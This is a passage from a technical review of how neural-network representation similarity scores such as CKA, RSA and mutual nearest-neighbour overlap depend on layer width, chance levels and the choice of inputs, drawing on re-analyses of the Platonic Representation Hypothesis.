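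Huh and colleagues kept only the highest score among all pairs of layers. Comparing a 24-layer model with a 32-layer one gives 768 pairs, and the highest of 768 chance scores is higher than a typical one. The expected gap between the two grows at most in proportion to √log *M*, where *M* is the number of pairs. Layers also differ in effective dimension, and therefore in chance level, so picking the highest score favours layers with a high chance level.

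The remedy is to include the search over layer pairs in the calibration. For each shuffle, one applies the same reordering to all the layers of one model, compares all pairs of layers and keeps the highest score. One then compares the real maximum with these shuffled maxima. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* tested this on synthetic models with 2 to 128 layers of unrelated random numbers. The highest raw CKA rose with the number of layers. Calibrating the maximum removed this rise, whereas calibrating each pair separately and then taking the highest result did not.

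### Debiased CKA

Debiased CKA removes the effect of the diagonals by a formula, without shuffling. It uses an estimator that Song and colleagues published in 2012. Let *K̃* and *L̃* be the Gram matrices with zeros on their diagonals, *S*_K and *S*_L the sums of all their entries, and *r*_K and *r*_L their lists of row sums. Then

*H*(*K*, *L*) = [tr(*K̃L̃*) + *S*_K *S*_L/((*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)) − 2(*r*_K·*r*_L)/(*n* − 2)] / (*n*(*n* − 3)).

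The first term compares the similarities between different inputs, and the other two centre them without reintroducing the diagonal entries. Debiased CKA is *H*(*K*, *L*)/√(*H*(*K*, *K*)*H*(*L*, *L*)). For unrelated layers, the numerator averages zero at any width, so individual scores can be slightly negative.

Nguyen and colleagues used this estimator so they could compute CKA on batches of 256 images and average the results. On such a batch, the ordinary formula would give two unrelated random layers of 4,096 units a CKA of 0.94. The chance level therefore does not explain their finding that wide networks differ inside the block structure.

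In simulations with a shared signal, debiased CKA and calibrated CKA gave nearly the same scores. Calibration takes more computation, but it also works for measures that have no debiasing formula, and it can account for the search over layers.

Another estimator, from *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, also corrects for having observed only some of the units. In the same simulations with a shared signal, it stayed close to its maximum whatever the ratio of units to inputs. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* treats this as a failure to correct for width. But the estimator is meant to estimate the similarity one would find with unlimited units, where the independent noise of single units would average out. Researchers who record a few hundred neurons in a brain may want that number, but someone comparing two complete layers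 has no unobserved units to correct for.

### The trend between vision and language after calibration

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* repeated the comparison by Huh and colleagues with calibrated scores, for 12 language models and 17 vision models on 1,024 image-caption pairs. Layer widths ranged from about one fifth of the number of inputs to eight times that number. If the activations were random numbers, the chance level of CKA between a 768-unit vision layer and a language layer would be 0.46 when the language layer had 1,024 units and 0.62 when it had 8,192.

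The re-analysis measured the trend by correlating each similarity score with the language model's capability rank. The rows for Procrustes similarity and the RV coefficient cover only the 48 pairs that involve DINOv2 vision models, while the other rows cover all 204 pairs.

| Measure | Correlation with capability, raw | Correlation with capability, calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
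| RBF CKA | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| RV coefficient | 0.92 | 0.31 |
| Mutual k-NN, *k* = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Mutual k-NN, *k* = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| CKNNA, *k* = 10 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

Calibration hardly affects the neighbour scores, as expected with a chance level of 1%. The trend in the global measures becomes much weaker, but the exact values depend on the models included. The correlation for linear CKA, which is the same quantity as the RV coefficient of centred activations, falls from 0.86 to 0.45 on the full set, which is still not zero, and from 0.92 to 0.31 on the DINOv2 pairs.

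These correlations measure how consistently a score rises with capability, so even a very shallow rise can give a high correlation. This may be why raw CKA has a correlation of 0.86 in the re-analysis, although Huh and colleagues saw only a very weak trend. They had already set CKA aside, so the re-analysis does not remove their main evidence.

All 204 pairs still scored significantly above chance on both CKA and mutual k-NN, most of them with the lowest *p*-value that 500 shuffles allow. Vision and language models therefore share some global structure, but the calibrated scores give little sign that more capable language models share more of it.

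The row for debiased CKA shows that width is only part of the explanation. Debiased CKA already has an average chance level close to zero for any one pair of layers, yet its raw scores still have a correlation of 0.65 with capability. Calibration removes this remaining correlation. It accounts for the average chance level, the search over layers, and how widely chance scores vary, but the re-analysis does not separate their effects.

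The re-analysis also varied how local the comparison was. With an RBF kernel of bandwidth 0.1, raw CKA was close to 1 for all pairs and calibrated CKA was close to 0, which the researchers interpret as disagreement about exact local distances. This is weak evidence, because at this bandwidth almost every input resembles only itself, so both similarity matrices are nearly diagonal and leave little to compare. At bandwidths of 2 and 5, the similarity was significant but stopped growing with capability. Mutual k-NN also grew less clearly at *k* = 100 than at *k* = 10. The results therefore fit local agreement that grows with capability better than local agreement alone.

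### Could width increase real agreement?

Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, doubt that the behaviour of random matrices explains why wide models score higher, because real representations are highly structured. They propose instead that width brings representations closer to a shared structure.

The argument starts from the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a network assigns a direction to each attribute an input can have, such as being striped or taking place indoors, and represents an input as a weighted sum of its attributes' directions. The inner product of two inputs' representations then has three parts.

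- Attributes that the two inputs share contribute a signal. Which attributes an input has is a fact about the input, so the signal is similar in all networks.
- Pairs of different attributes contribute interference whenever their directions are not at right angles. This part depends on how a particular network has arranged its directions.
- Imperfect learning contributes noise.

A layer that represents more attributes than it has units cannot place all their directions at right angles, but a wider layer can come closer. Suppose every input has 32 equally weighted attributes and the directions are random. Each shared attribute then adds 1/32, or 0.031, to the inner product of two inputs. Interference between two inputs with no shared attributes is typically about 1/√*d*, which is 0.036 for 768 units and 0.016 for 4,096. Interference can outweigh a shared attribute and change which of two inputs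 is closer, but this happens less often in the wider layer. Two wide networks should therefore agree more on both similarities and neighbours. Calibration against shuffled inputs would not remove this agreement from the score, because shuffling destroys it.

To test the idea, Bangachev and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the representations of 30 models. A sparse autoencoder learns a large set of directions and approximates each activation vector using a few of them. The learned directions were closer to right angles in wider representations, as the explanation requires. But random directions also get closer to right angles as the dimension grows, and the autoencoders start from random directions. The result therefore shows that wider representations have room for less interference, but not that less interference causes the models to agree.

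They also found that the angles between activation vectors were no closer to right angles in wider models, and they take this to rule out chance as the explanation. This would be a strong argument if it held for centred activations, because then neither the effective dimension nor the chance level of CKA would grow with width. However, they report it for raw embeddings, which can share a large mean component that keeps all the vectors at small angles to one another. CKA removes this component. The thresholds measured on the two families of vision models are more direct evidence about CKA, and they did rise with width.

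The general objection to random matrices is also weaker against calibration than against the formula *d*/(*n* + *d*), because calibration shuffles the real activations, with all their structure. The two explanations are compatible, since a score can contain a chance level and an agreement that both rise with width.

### Agreement that needs no learning

Wide layers can also agree simply because each resembles the shared inputs. A random linear layer approximately preserves the inner products of its inputs, and the approximation improves with width because each inner product is a sum over more units. If the inputs vary equally in *a* independent directions, two random linear layers of width *d* have a CKA of about *d*/(*d* + *a*), even with unlimited inputs. For *a* = 100, the CKA is about 0.5 at a width of 100 and 0.9 at a width of 900.

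Two untrained layers can agree because both preserve the similarities among their inputs, and calibration does not remove this agreement. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* reports an apparent counterexample, in which pairs of unrelated random networks received the same Gaussian inputs, and calibrated CKA stayed at zero while raw CKA rose with width. That result cannot hold for all inputs, because random layers preserve similarities well when the inputs vary in few directions relative to the width, and the real pairing then scores higher than a shuffled one. Comparing trained networks with untrained ones of the same width would show how much training adds to a calibrated score.

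### Evidence that does not rest on similarity scores

If wide networks really become more alike, their predictions should too. Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths at Realistic Scales*. They scaled the starting weights and learning rates so that wide networks still learn features instead of staying close to their random starting point. Early in training, sufficiently wide networks of different widths had the same loss curves and made the same predictions on individual test inputs. On CIFAR-5m, a much larger version of CIFAR-10, this held throughout training. The networks' internal representations were also consistent across large widths.

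On harder tasks, including ImageNet and language modelling, differences between widths grew during training. Part of the difference came from variation in the starting weights. This variation shrinks in inverse proportion to width, and averaging several networks removes it. But averages of narrow networks still did worse than a single wide network, so narrow networks also differ systematically from wide ones, and reduced random variation does not fully explain why wide networks agree.

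Braun and colleagues' construction showed that networks with similar predictions can have dissimilar hidden layers. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) study a family of models that includes autoregressive language models, which predict text one token at a time. They prove that two such models can have output distributions with a very small Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much distributions differ, and still have dissimilar representations. They then define a stricter distance between output distributions and prove that models close in this distance do have similar representations. In their synthetic experiments, wider networks were closer in the stricter distance and also had more similar representations. This suggests that width does make representations more similar, rather than only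 raising the scores, by bringing the models' outputs closer together, though the evidence comes only from small, controlled problems.

### Which part of the width effect survives

For networks of the same design trained on the same data, the evidence suggests that wider networks really do agree more. Morcos and colleagues found this when they compared a fixed number of units, and Vyas and colleagues found it in the networks' predictions. The increase has a limit in heavily overparameterised networks, where a few inputs can dominate whole layers and make those layers look unique to each model. It is less clear how much of the increase comes from learning and how much from preserving the inputs more faithfully.

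The growth of raw CKA between vision and language models is much weaker evidence, because a large part of it disappears after correcting for chance and for the search over layers. The growth in mutual k-NN survives, but it follows capability, and the more capable language models in these comparisons differ in more than width. Bangachev and colleagues examined how agreement between 435 pairs of representations relates to the models' properties, and singled out the amount of training data and the year of release as positive influences. Width affects performance even in a controlled experiment. When Nguyen and colleagues made 14-layer ResNets ten times wider, CIFAR-10 accuracy rose from 92.0% to 96.0%. Testing whether width itself brings vision and language models closer together would require varying it while holding depth and training data fixed, and then comparing models that perform equally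 well.

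## Why does a score of agreement depend on the inputs?

Drawing more inputs from the same distribution reduces the sampling error in a similarity score, but the score converges to a value specific to that distribution. The same two networks can have a very different score on another distribution, even with unlimited inputs.

### Linear CKA for a whole distribution

Let *P* be the input distribution, and let *f*(*x*) and *g*(*x*) be the activation vectors of networks A and B for an input *x*. Write Σ_AB for the matrix of covariances between A's units and B's units when *x* comes from *P*, and Σ_AA and Σ_BB for the covariances among each network's own units. The second formula for linear CKA used *Y*ᵀ*X*, which is *n* − 1 times the covariances in the sample. As *n* grows and the widths stay fixed, the sample covariances approach those of *P*, so the score approaches

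CKA_P = ‖Σ_AB‖² / (‖Σ_AA‖ ‖Σ_BB‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The functions *f* and *g* come from the weights and do not depend on *P*. Every covariance, however, is an average over *P*, and so are the means that centring subtracts.

Suppose each input has three uncorrelated properties, *u*₁, *u*₂ and *u*₃, each with mean zero. The first two have variance 1, and *u*₃ has variance *v*. Network A outputs (*u*₁, *u*₂) and network B outputs (*u*₁, *u*₂, *u*₃). For example, the inputs might be photographs, with *u*₃ measuring how warm or cold their colours are.

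Σ_AA has two ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its size is √2. Σ_BB has 1, 1 and *v* on its diagonal, so its size is √(2 + *v*²). Σ_AB contains two ones, and its squared size is 2. Therefore

CKA_P = 2 / (√2 × √(2 + *v*²)) = √(2/(2 + *v*²)).

| Variance of *u*₃ | Share of B's variance due to *u*₃ | Linear CKA |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1 |
| 1 | 33% | 0.82 |
| 4 | 67% | 0.33 |
| 9 | 82% | 0.16 |

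Every row compares the same two networks on different inputs. They agree perfectly on black-and-white photographs but hardly agree on brightly coloured ones. The canonical correlations would be 1 in every row, as in the four-input example, because CCA is unaffected by anything B represents that A does not.

Now let *u*₃ be +3 or −3, equally often, on 1% of the inputs and 0 on the rest. Over all inputs, its variance is 0.01 × 9 = 0.09 and CKA is √(2/2.0081), or 0.998. On the 1% alone, its variance is 9 and CKA is 0.16. The overall score is close to 1 even though the two networks represent these inputs very differently.

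One remedy is to score each input separately by comparing how it relates to the other inputs in each network. *Investigating the Effects of Fairness Interventions Using Pointwise Representational Similarity* (2023) takes this approach and finds that inputs from outside the usual distribution are more likely to have dissimilar representations.

### Which inputs, how often and how densely

The score in the example depends on its inputs in several ways. The most basic is that it depends on which inputs can occur at all. If *u*₃ is zero for every input that *P* can produce, no number of inputs from *P* will distinguish B from a network that ignores *u*₃. A small sample can also miss a difference by chance. A sample of 100 inputs has a 37% chance of containing none of the 1% on which A and B differ, and CKA is then exactly 1.

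The score also depends on how often each kind of input occurs, and the score for a mixture can fall outside the range of the scores for its parts. Suppose that half the inputs are kitchens and half are beaches. Both networks have one unit that outputs 2 for kitchens and −2 for beaches, and a second unit with a variance of 1 that is unrelated to anything in the other network. Within either group, the first unit is constant and only the unrelated units vary, so CKA is 0. Over the mixture, the first unit has a variance of 4 in both networks, and CKA is 16/17, or about 0.94, entirely because both networks distinguish kitchens from beaches.

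Neighbour scores also depend on how densely the inputs fill the distribution. If all the properties in the three-property example are normally distributed and *u*₃ has a standard deviation of 0.1, linear CKA is above 0.9999. Consider an input whose three properties are all zero, using straight-line distances and *k* = 10. In a gallery of 1,000 inputs, its tenth neighbour in network A is about 0.14 away. Differences in *u*₃ are of similar size or smaller, and the two networks' neighbour lists share about 81% of their members. In a gallery of 100,000, the tenth neighbour is about 0.014 away. Most differences in *u*₃ are much larger than that, so the lists share only about 25% of their members.

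If *k* grows in proportion to the gallery, to 1,000 neighbours among 100,000 inputs, the lists again cover the nearest 1% and the overlap returns to 81%. Keeping *k* fixed therefore tests finer distinctions as the gallery grows, while keeping the share *k*/*n* fixed tests the same distinctions with less sampling error. Two studies that both use *k* = 10 measure different things if their galleries differ in size.

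Local versions of CKA have a milder form of the problem. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) compared vision models on 500 random subsets of images. Linear CKA was stable with 10,000 images per subset, whereas RBF CKA with a bandwidth of 0.2 still varied slightly more with 30,000. Most variants became stable at about ten images per ImageNet class. Details of particular images influence a local measure more, so it needs more images to average them out.

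### What carries over to another distribution

Agreement on *P* does imply something about another distribution *Q*, provided that *Q* only changes how often inputs occur, and by a limited amount. Let *s*_A(*x*, *x*′) be the similarity of two inputs in network A, for example the inner product of their activation vectors without centring, and *s*_B(*x*, *x*′) the similarity in B. Draw *x* and *x*′ independently from *P*, and let *D*_P be the mean of (*s*_A(*x*, *x*′) − *s*_B(*x*, *x*′))². Suppose that no input is more than *c* times as probable under *Q* as under *P*. Then

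*D*_Q = Σ *Q*(*x*)*Q*(*x*′)(*s*_A − *s*_B)² ≤ Σ *cP*(*x*) *cP*(*x*′)(*s*_A − *s*_B)² = *c*²*D*_P,

with the sums over all pairs of inputs. The inequality holds because the squared differences are never negative. The factor is *c*² because a pair contains two inputs, each of which can be up to *c* times as frequent.

The three-property example shows that the bound can be exact. When *u*₃ is ±3 on 1% of the inputs, the two similarities differ by *u*₃*u*₃′, so *D*_P is 0.09², or 0.0081. If *Q* contains only that 1%, then *c* is 100 and *D*_Q is 9², or 81, which is exactly 10,000 times *D*_P.

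The guarantee is thus useful when *Q* changes the proportions of inputs only modestly. If *Q* doubles the share of some inputs, the mean squared difference grows at most fourfold. If *Q* consists of a kind of input that makes up a thousandth of *P*, the limit is a millionfold, so agreement on *P* would have to be extremely close to guarantee much agreement on *Q*. If *Q* includes inputs that *P* never produces, no finite *c* exists and the guarantee doesn't apply. For example, two networks can agree on every photograph but differ in any way on drawings.

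The bound does not hold for CKA, because CKA centres and normalises, and both operations depend on the distribution. In the version with normal distributions, where *u*₃ has a standard deviation of 0.1, let *Q* concentrate on inputs near the centre, so that *u*₁ and *u*₂ also have a standard deviation of 0.1. Here *c* is 100. The mean squared difference is 0.0001 under both distributions, but CKA falls from above 0.9999 to 0.82 because it measures that difference relative to the overall variation, which has shrunk.

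An approximation by Shi and colleagues also shows this dependence on the inputs. Suppose B's squared distances are an increasing function of A's, plus random scatter of size *σ*. When the effects of the function's curvature and the scatter are both small, 1 − CKA is roughly the loss due to curvature plus *σ*²/(2*ς*²), where *ς* measures how widely the squared distances vary among the inputs after the function is applied. The same scatter therefore lowers CKA more when the inputs are all about equally far apart.

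The bound does not apply to mutual *k*-NN either, because whether *x*′ is among the nearest neighbours of *x* depends on every other input in the gallery. In a gallery of animals, vehicles and furniture, two networks may both list mostly dogs as the neighbours of a husky. In a gallery of dogs, the lists depend on finer differences, which the first gallery hardly tested. The size of *D*_P is also a poor guide to ranks, because a tiny change can reverse them and a large one can leave them intact.

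The Triplet Similarity Index of Soares and colleagues is a rank score that does have a bound of this kind. Each of its comparisons involves only three inputs, so the argument above applies with three inputs in place of two, and the share of triplets on which two networks disagree is at most *c*³ times as large under *Q* as under *P*. If two networks disagree on 1% of triplets under *P* and *c* is 2, they disagree on at most 8% under *Q*.

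### Similarity inherited from the inputs

Two networks can also agree because both preserve the similarities among their inputs, as the random linear layers described earlier do. This agreement has little to do with what the networks learned, and calibration does not remove it.

Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) show how misleading a similarity score can be in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*. They made two random networks by adding strong noise to every weight of a ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier trained on ImageNet. On 20 images from CIFAR-10, the first layers of the two random networks had a CKA of 0.99. The original network and a version with further training on CIFAR-10 scored only 0.95, although they should have had much more in common than the two random networks.

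Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, found a similar result without damaging any weights. They compared a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 with an untrained one and with one trained to memorise random labels. CKA was high in the early layers in both comparisons, but the filters looked very different, and the features were not equally useful to linear classifiers trained on the activations.

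The correction by Cui and colleagues removes the part of each network's similarity matrix that the inputs can explain.

1. Compute the similarity matrix *K*₀ of the raw inputs, with the same kernel as for the networks.
2. Find the number *α* that makes *K* − *αK*₀ as small as possible in squared entries. This is a regression of *K* on *K*₀, with *α* = tr(*K*₀*K*)/tr(*K*₀²).
3. Do the same for *L*, with its own coefficient.
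4. Compute CKA from the two remainders, after removing their negative eigenvalues and rescaling, since CKA expects matrices without them.

For RSA, they apply the regression to squared distances and then take the rank correlation, which does not need the last adjustment.

Even a small remainder can matter. Suppose each network's matrix is *K*₀ plus a change one tenth the size of *K*₀, and the two changes are unrelated to each other and to *K*₀. The cosine between the matrices is 1/1.01, or about 0.99. Subtracting *K*₀ leaves only the two changes, whose cosine is 0. On the 20 images, the correction lowered the score of the random networks from 0.99 to 0.43 and that of the trained ones from 0.95 to 0.72, so the trained pair now scores higher, as expected. Some of the remaining 0.43 may be chance agreement, which is high with so few inputs.

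In a larger test of whether CKA can detect meaningful agreement, Cui and colleagues compared a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet with 50 trained on CIFAR-10. They counted how many of these pairs scored significantly higher than pairs of random networks. In the third and fourth of the eight blocks of layers, none of the 50 pairs passed this test with ordinary CKA, and all of them passed with corrected CKA. Averaged over the blocks, the correction raised the share of pairs that passed from 24% to 50% for CKA and from 2% to 25% for RSA. No pairs passed in the last four blocks, with or without the correction.

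The size of the improvement depends on how the random networks are made. An earlier version of the paper also reports results for random networks that keep the trained weights but shuffle them within each layer. With these networks, ordinary CKA already identified 41% of the pairs, and the correction raised this only to 51%.

The correction is more clearly useful when each score comes from a different set of inputs. Cui and colleagues took XLM-RoBERTa, a language model trained on 100 languages, and trained copies of it further on English, Spanish, Polish or Russian sentences. They compared each copy with the original on test sentences in that copy's language, and expected copies trained on languages less similar to English to differ more from the original. Ordinary CKA tended to show the opposite, with a rank correlation of −0.23 between similarity to English and score. After correction,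 the correlation was 0.72. The Russian copy had scored high because the Russian sentences themselves produced a similar structure in both networks.

The improvement was smaller for images, from 0.68 to 0.75, with photographs, clip art, sketches and quick drawings as the domains. The correction barely helped predict which networks would have similar accuracy on corrupted images (0.139 before, 0.145 after).

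Cui and colleagues say that the original CKA is still meaningful for networks compared within a single domain, and that the correction should lead to similar conclusions there. They add that in some neuroscience applications, the structure of the inputs is part of what researchers want to measure. The correction also assumes that this structure enters the similarity matrix as one additive term, which is less plausible in deep layers. If two networks have both learned to preserve a similarity visible in the pixels, the correction removes that agreement too, so networks with a low corrected score may still have something in common.

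### Different features with the same geometry

The score is harder to interpret when two networks respond to different properties that happen to vary together in the chosen inputs. *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2022) describes one system that represents how shiny objects are and another that represents their shape. If objects of similar shininess also have similar shapes, as balloons and light bulbs do, the two systems produce similar tables of distances.

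Dujmović and colleagues first demonstrate this dependence with two known functions. In one system, the similarity of two inputs depends on the straight-line distance between them, and in the other on the angle between them. The inputs are points in a plane, grouped into clusters that stand for birds, dogs, aeroplanes and bicycles. The two similarity matrices are highly correlated for birds and bicycles, where distance and angle vary together, but not for dogs and aeroplanes, where they don't. The researchers call the high score a mimic effect and its dependence on the chosen inputs a modulation effect.

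They then trained four VGG-16 image classifiers, one on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and three on images with a single added pixel whose position indicated the class. For one of the three, they chose the ten pixel positions so that the distances between them matched the distances between the classes in the ordinary network. For the other two, the distances between positions were either unrelated to or negatively correlated with those class distances.

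All three learned to rely on the pixel. They classified images perfectly when it was present and performed at about chance without it, while the ordinary network did not use it. With the pixel present, the RSA score between the ordinary network and the network trained on matched positions was close to the score between two ordinary networks. The other two networks scored much lower. On images without the pixel, all three scores were low.

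The network trained on matched positions seems to have relied on the pixel in more than its final classifier. If it had learned ordinary features as well, Dujmović and colleagues argue, the other two networks would also have scored high. Its low score on images without the pixel also suggests that it had not learned ordinary features, since those features were still present in the images.

The same method worked with brain recordings. The researchers took images that an earlier experiment had shown to macaques and added a small patch that the animals had never seen. They placed the patch so that the distances between its positions in different images matched the distances between the animals' responses to those images in the inferior temporal cortex, an area involved in recognising objects. A network that relied entirely on the patch matched the macaque recordings as well as a network trained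 on ImageNet and then on the unmodified images.

In both experiments, the researchers copied the geometry of one system into the inputs of the other, which is not how ordinary image datasets arise. They respond that real categories form hierarchies. Dogs and cats are closer to each other than to ships in shape, colour and texture, so networks that use different properties may still arrange the categories similarly. The researchers tested this by placing the pixels according to a hierarchy of categories instead of a measured geometry, and concluded that misleadingly high scores are plausible with commonly used datasets. It is still unknown how often such scores occur with networks that were not trained on artificial clues.

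Subtracting the similarity of the raw inputs would do little here. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, and one pixel accounts for only three of them, so the clue barely affects *K*₀. A regression on the pixel's position could remove the clue's effect, but only if the researcher already knew about the clue. Comparing the networks on images without the clue is more informative because it separates the two properties.

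### Symmetries among the inputs

Inputs can also make networks that do the same job look different. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026), in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, study inputs with a symmetry, such as an image that is equally likely to appear at any angle. Their simplest network has four units that respond most strongly to angles 90 degrees apart, and each unit's response falls to zero 90 degrees from its preferred angle. Turning all four preferred angles by the same amount does not affect performance on any task that treats all angles alike, provided the later layers adjust.

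Shifting the units' preferred angles can change the similarity matrix. For example, the test inputs might be at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. If the units prefer exactly these angles, each input activates one unit, and different inputs have a similarity of 0. If the preferred angles are shifted by 45 degrees, each input activates two units equally, and adjacent inputs have a similarity of 0.5. No rotation of the activation vectors maps one set of responses onto the other, because a rotation would preserve the similarities.

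Linear CKA between the two versions is 0.82 on these four inputs. Rotating all four by 22.5 degrees puts them halfway between the two sets of preferred angles. Both versions then have the same similarity matrix, so CKA is 1. When the test inputs cover all angles equally often, CKA is about 0.94. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth make the general point that the choice of test inputs can hide or exaggerate such a difference.

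The effect also appeared in 1,000 small networks trained to reconstruct 180 rotated copies of a single handwritten Japanese character. CKA between two networks fell as the difference between their preferred angles grew, with a correlation of −0.91. A network's preferred angle had no clear relation to how well it reconstructed the images (a correlation of 0.03).

More units reduce the effect if each still responds to the same range of angles. For two inputs 90 degrees apart, the range over which their similarity can vary falls from 0.5 with 4 units to about 0.10 with 8 and 0.02 with 16. This is another way wider layers can come to agree. But the number of units does not always predict the size of the effect. In some training runs with 15 units, the units lined up in only four directions, and a penalty on activity silenced all but four units.

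Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth do not always consider the dependence on inputs a fault, since some researchers want to know how a layer arranges its responses. The two versions are also not equivalent for tasks in which some angles are special, such as telling a 6 from a 9. In three standard vision models, similarity matrices also changed with the angle of the images, but this does not establish functional equivalence because the models may well treat upright images differently. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth also note that the correction by Cui and colleagues cannot remove the effect in general. A measure that ignored the symmetry would have to be designed for that specific symmetry.

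### Moving a few inputs

A handful of inputs can dominate linear CKA if their activation vectors are very long. Davari and colleagues work out how far the score can fall when one compares a layer with a copy of itself in which some inputs have moved. Let *X* be the centred activations for *n* inputs, and move a share *ρ* of them by a distance *t* in one direction. Let *m* be the average activation vector of these inputs before the move. As *t* grows without limit,

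CKA → (*ρ*/(1 − *ρ*)) × (‖*m*‖² / mean ‖*x*‖²) × √*D*,

where *D* is the effective dimension of the original layer.

The formula follows from approximating the copy's Gram matrix *L* for large *t*. Let *w* be the vector with entry 1 − *ρ* for each moved input and −*ρ* for each of the others. When *t* is large, the difference between moved and unmoved inputs dominates *L*, which is approximately *t*²*ww*ᵀ. Linear CKA then approaches *w*ᵀ*Kw*/(‖*w*‖²‖*K*‖). Because *X* is centred, *w*ᵀ*X* is the sum of the moved rows, *nρm*, so the numerator is *n*²*ρ*²‖*m*‖². In the denominator, ‖*w*‖² is *nρ*(1 − *ρ*), and ‖*K*‖ is tr *K*/√*D*, or *n* times the mean of ‖*x*‖² divided by √*D*. Substituting these gives the limit.

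When one input among 10,000 is moved, *ρ*/(1 − *ρ*) is 1/9,999. If that input's activation vector had an average length and the effective dimension is 25, CKA falls towards 0.0005 as the input moves farther away, even though the other 9,999 inputs have not moved. The drop is smaller if the input was already far from the mean. In the four-input example, moving *d* far away lowers the CKA between network A and its altered copy to 0.84, while moving *c*, which lies near the mean, lowers it to 0.003.

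The same mechanism can also make CKA misleadingly high. If two networks both map the same input far from the others, both Gram matrices approach a multiple of *ww*ᵀ, and CKA approaches 1 regardless of how the networks represent the other inputs.

In one of several tests of this effect, Davari and colleagues drew 10,000 points from each of two neighbouring 1,000-dimensional cubes and moved one cube away from the other. The distances between points within each cube stayed the same, but linear and RBF CKA quickly fell below 0.2. The exception was RBF CKA with a bandwidth of 0.2 times the median distance, which did not change because it compares only close neighbours.

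They also took the activations from the last hidden layer of a CIFAR-10 classifier and moved those of one class in a direction that crossed none of the boundaries between classes. A single linear classifier could still sort both the original and the altered activations with over 90% accuracy, but the CKA between the two sets fell to almost zero. Moving the activations of one image out of 10,000 had a similar effect, though they had to move much further.

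The researchers then trained a network to produce chosen CKA values between its own layers while preserving its outputs. Making all layers as similar as possible reduced accuracy from 85.9% to 85.5%, and making them as dissimilar as possible reduced it to 85.4%. They also made the table of CKA values look like a Christmas tree. In the last hidden layer of the network with maximally similar layers, training had moved part of one class away from the rest, although the objective did not specify this.

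In wide ResNets, the same procedure removed the block structure that Nguyen and colleagues had described and changed accuracy by less than one percentage point. Wide networks can therefore perform well without the block structure, but the experiment does not show that the structure is an artefact when ordinary training produces it.

Davari and colleagues say they do not mean to cast doubt on linear CKA in general, and that some of these changes may not occur in many applications. They advise using several measures and being especially careful with models whose training is unknown or uncontrolled, such as pretrained models from public collections. Nguyen and colleagues found images that dominate whole layers, so such outliers can arise without anyone planting them.

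Scores that use only the order of distances are less sensitive to outliers. Soares and colleagues adapted the test to 1,000 random points and to 10,000 activation vectors from a vision transformer, moving 2% of them by increasing amounts. The bounds on these scores depend only on the share of outliers, not on how far they move. In the Triplet Similarity Index, if 98% of the inputs stay where they are, about 0.98³, or 94%, of the triplets contain no moved input, so the order of their distances cannot change. The index can therefore miss a rare disagreement. Two networks that differ only in where they place 2% of the inputs always score at least 0.94, even if those inputs matter most.

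## How far do measured scores move when the inputs change?

Constructed examples show that a similarity score can depend heavily on the inputs used to compute it. Several research groups have tested how much it does in practice by running the same trained networks on different inputs.

Changing the inputs can change the similarity scores of pairs of networks, and it may also change how the pairs rank. Suppose three pairs of networks score 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 on photographs and 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 on drawings. Every score has halved, but the ranking is the same. A stable ranking is enough to identify which of several networks most resembles a given one, but measuring how much two networks agree requires the scores themselves to be stable.

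### From a thousand candidates to 15 million

*Back into Plato's Cave* kept the 1,024 Wikipedia pairs of Huh and colleagues as queries, the inputs whose neighbours are looked up, and enlarged only the gallery. It used a million English pairs from the same Wikipedia collection, then 15 million pairs from LAION, a collection of captioned web images. It mainly compared the vision model DINOv2 with the 3-billion-parameter version of the language model OpenLLaMA.

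Nearest neighbours are closer in a larger gallery. When the gallery grew from 1,024 candidates to a million, the average cosine between an image and its nearest neighbour in DINOv2 rose from 0.799 to 0.906. For captions in OpenLLaMA, it rose from 0.502 to 0.757. In the small gallery, two models may share a nearest neighbour merely because nothing closer is available. With more candidates, each model's nearest neighbour can match the input more closely, but in a different respect. For a photograph of a car, the nearest neighbour in the vision model may be a car in the same pose, while the nearest neighbour in the language model is a caption that names the same make of car.

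Agreement between the two models fell sharply.

| Gallery | Mutual k-NN, *k* = 1 | Mutual k-NN, *k* = 10 | Chance level, *k* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 pairs (Wikipedia) | 0.058 | 0.135 | 0.0098 |
| 15 million pairs (LAION) | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.0000007 |

At *k* = 10, the models shared an average of 1.35 neighbours per query in the small gallery and about 0.08 in the largest.

A score of 0.008 is still about 12,000 times the chance level for 15 million candidates. The paper gives a factor of about 800, which would fit a gallery of one million. The researchers reply that beating chance is not the same as convergence, since two identical representations would share all their neighbours in a gallery of any size. They also found that most of the remaining matches in the larger galleries were near-duplicates their filter had missed, such as the same picture cropped a few pixels differently.

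Even two nearly identical networks can lose much of their overlap when the gallery grows at a fixed *k*, so the fall alone doesn't show that vision and language models are organised differently. The researchers therefore enlarged the gallery in the same way for pairs within one modality, such as two sizes of OpenLLaMA, or DINOv2 and CLIP's vision encoder. These pairs kept scores between 0.35 and 0.62. DINOv2 and CLIP are a harder test than two sizes of one language model, because they learned from different data with different objectives.

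The comparison shows that agreement between vision and language is coarser than agreement within a modality, but some of the difference may come from the captions instead of the models. Two vision models receive the same image, whereas a language model receives a caption that leaves out much of what the image shows.

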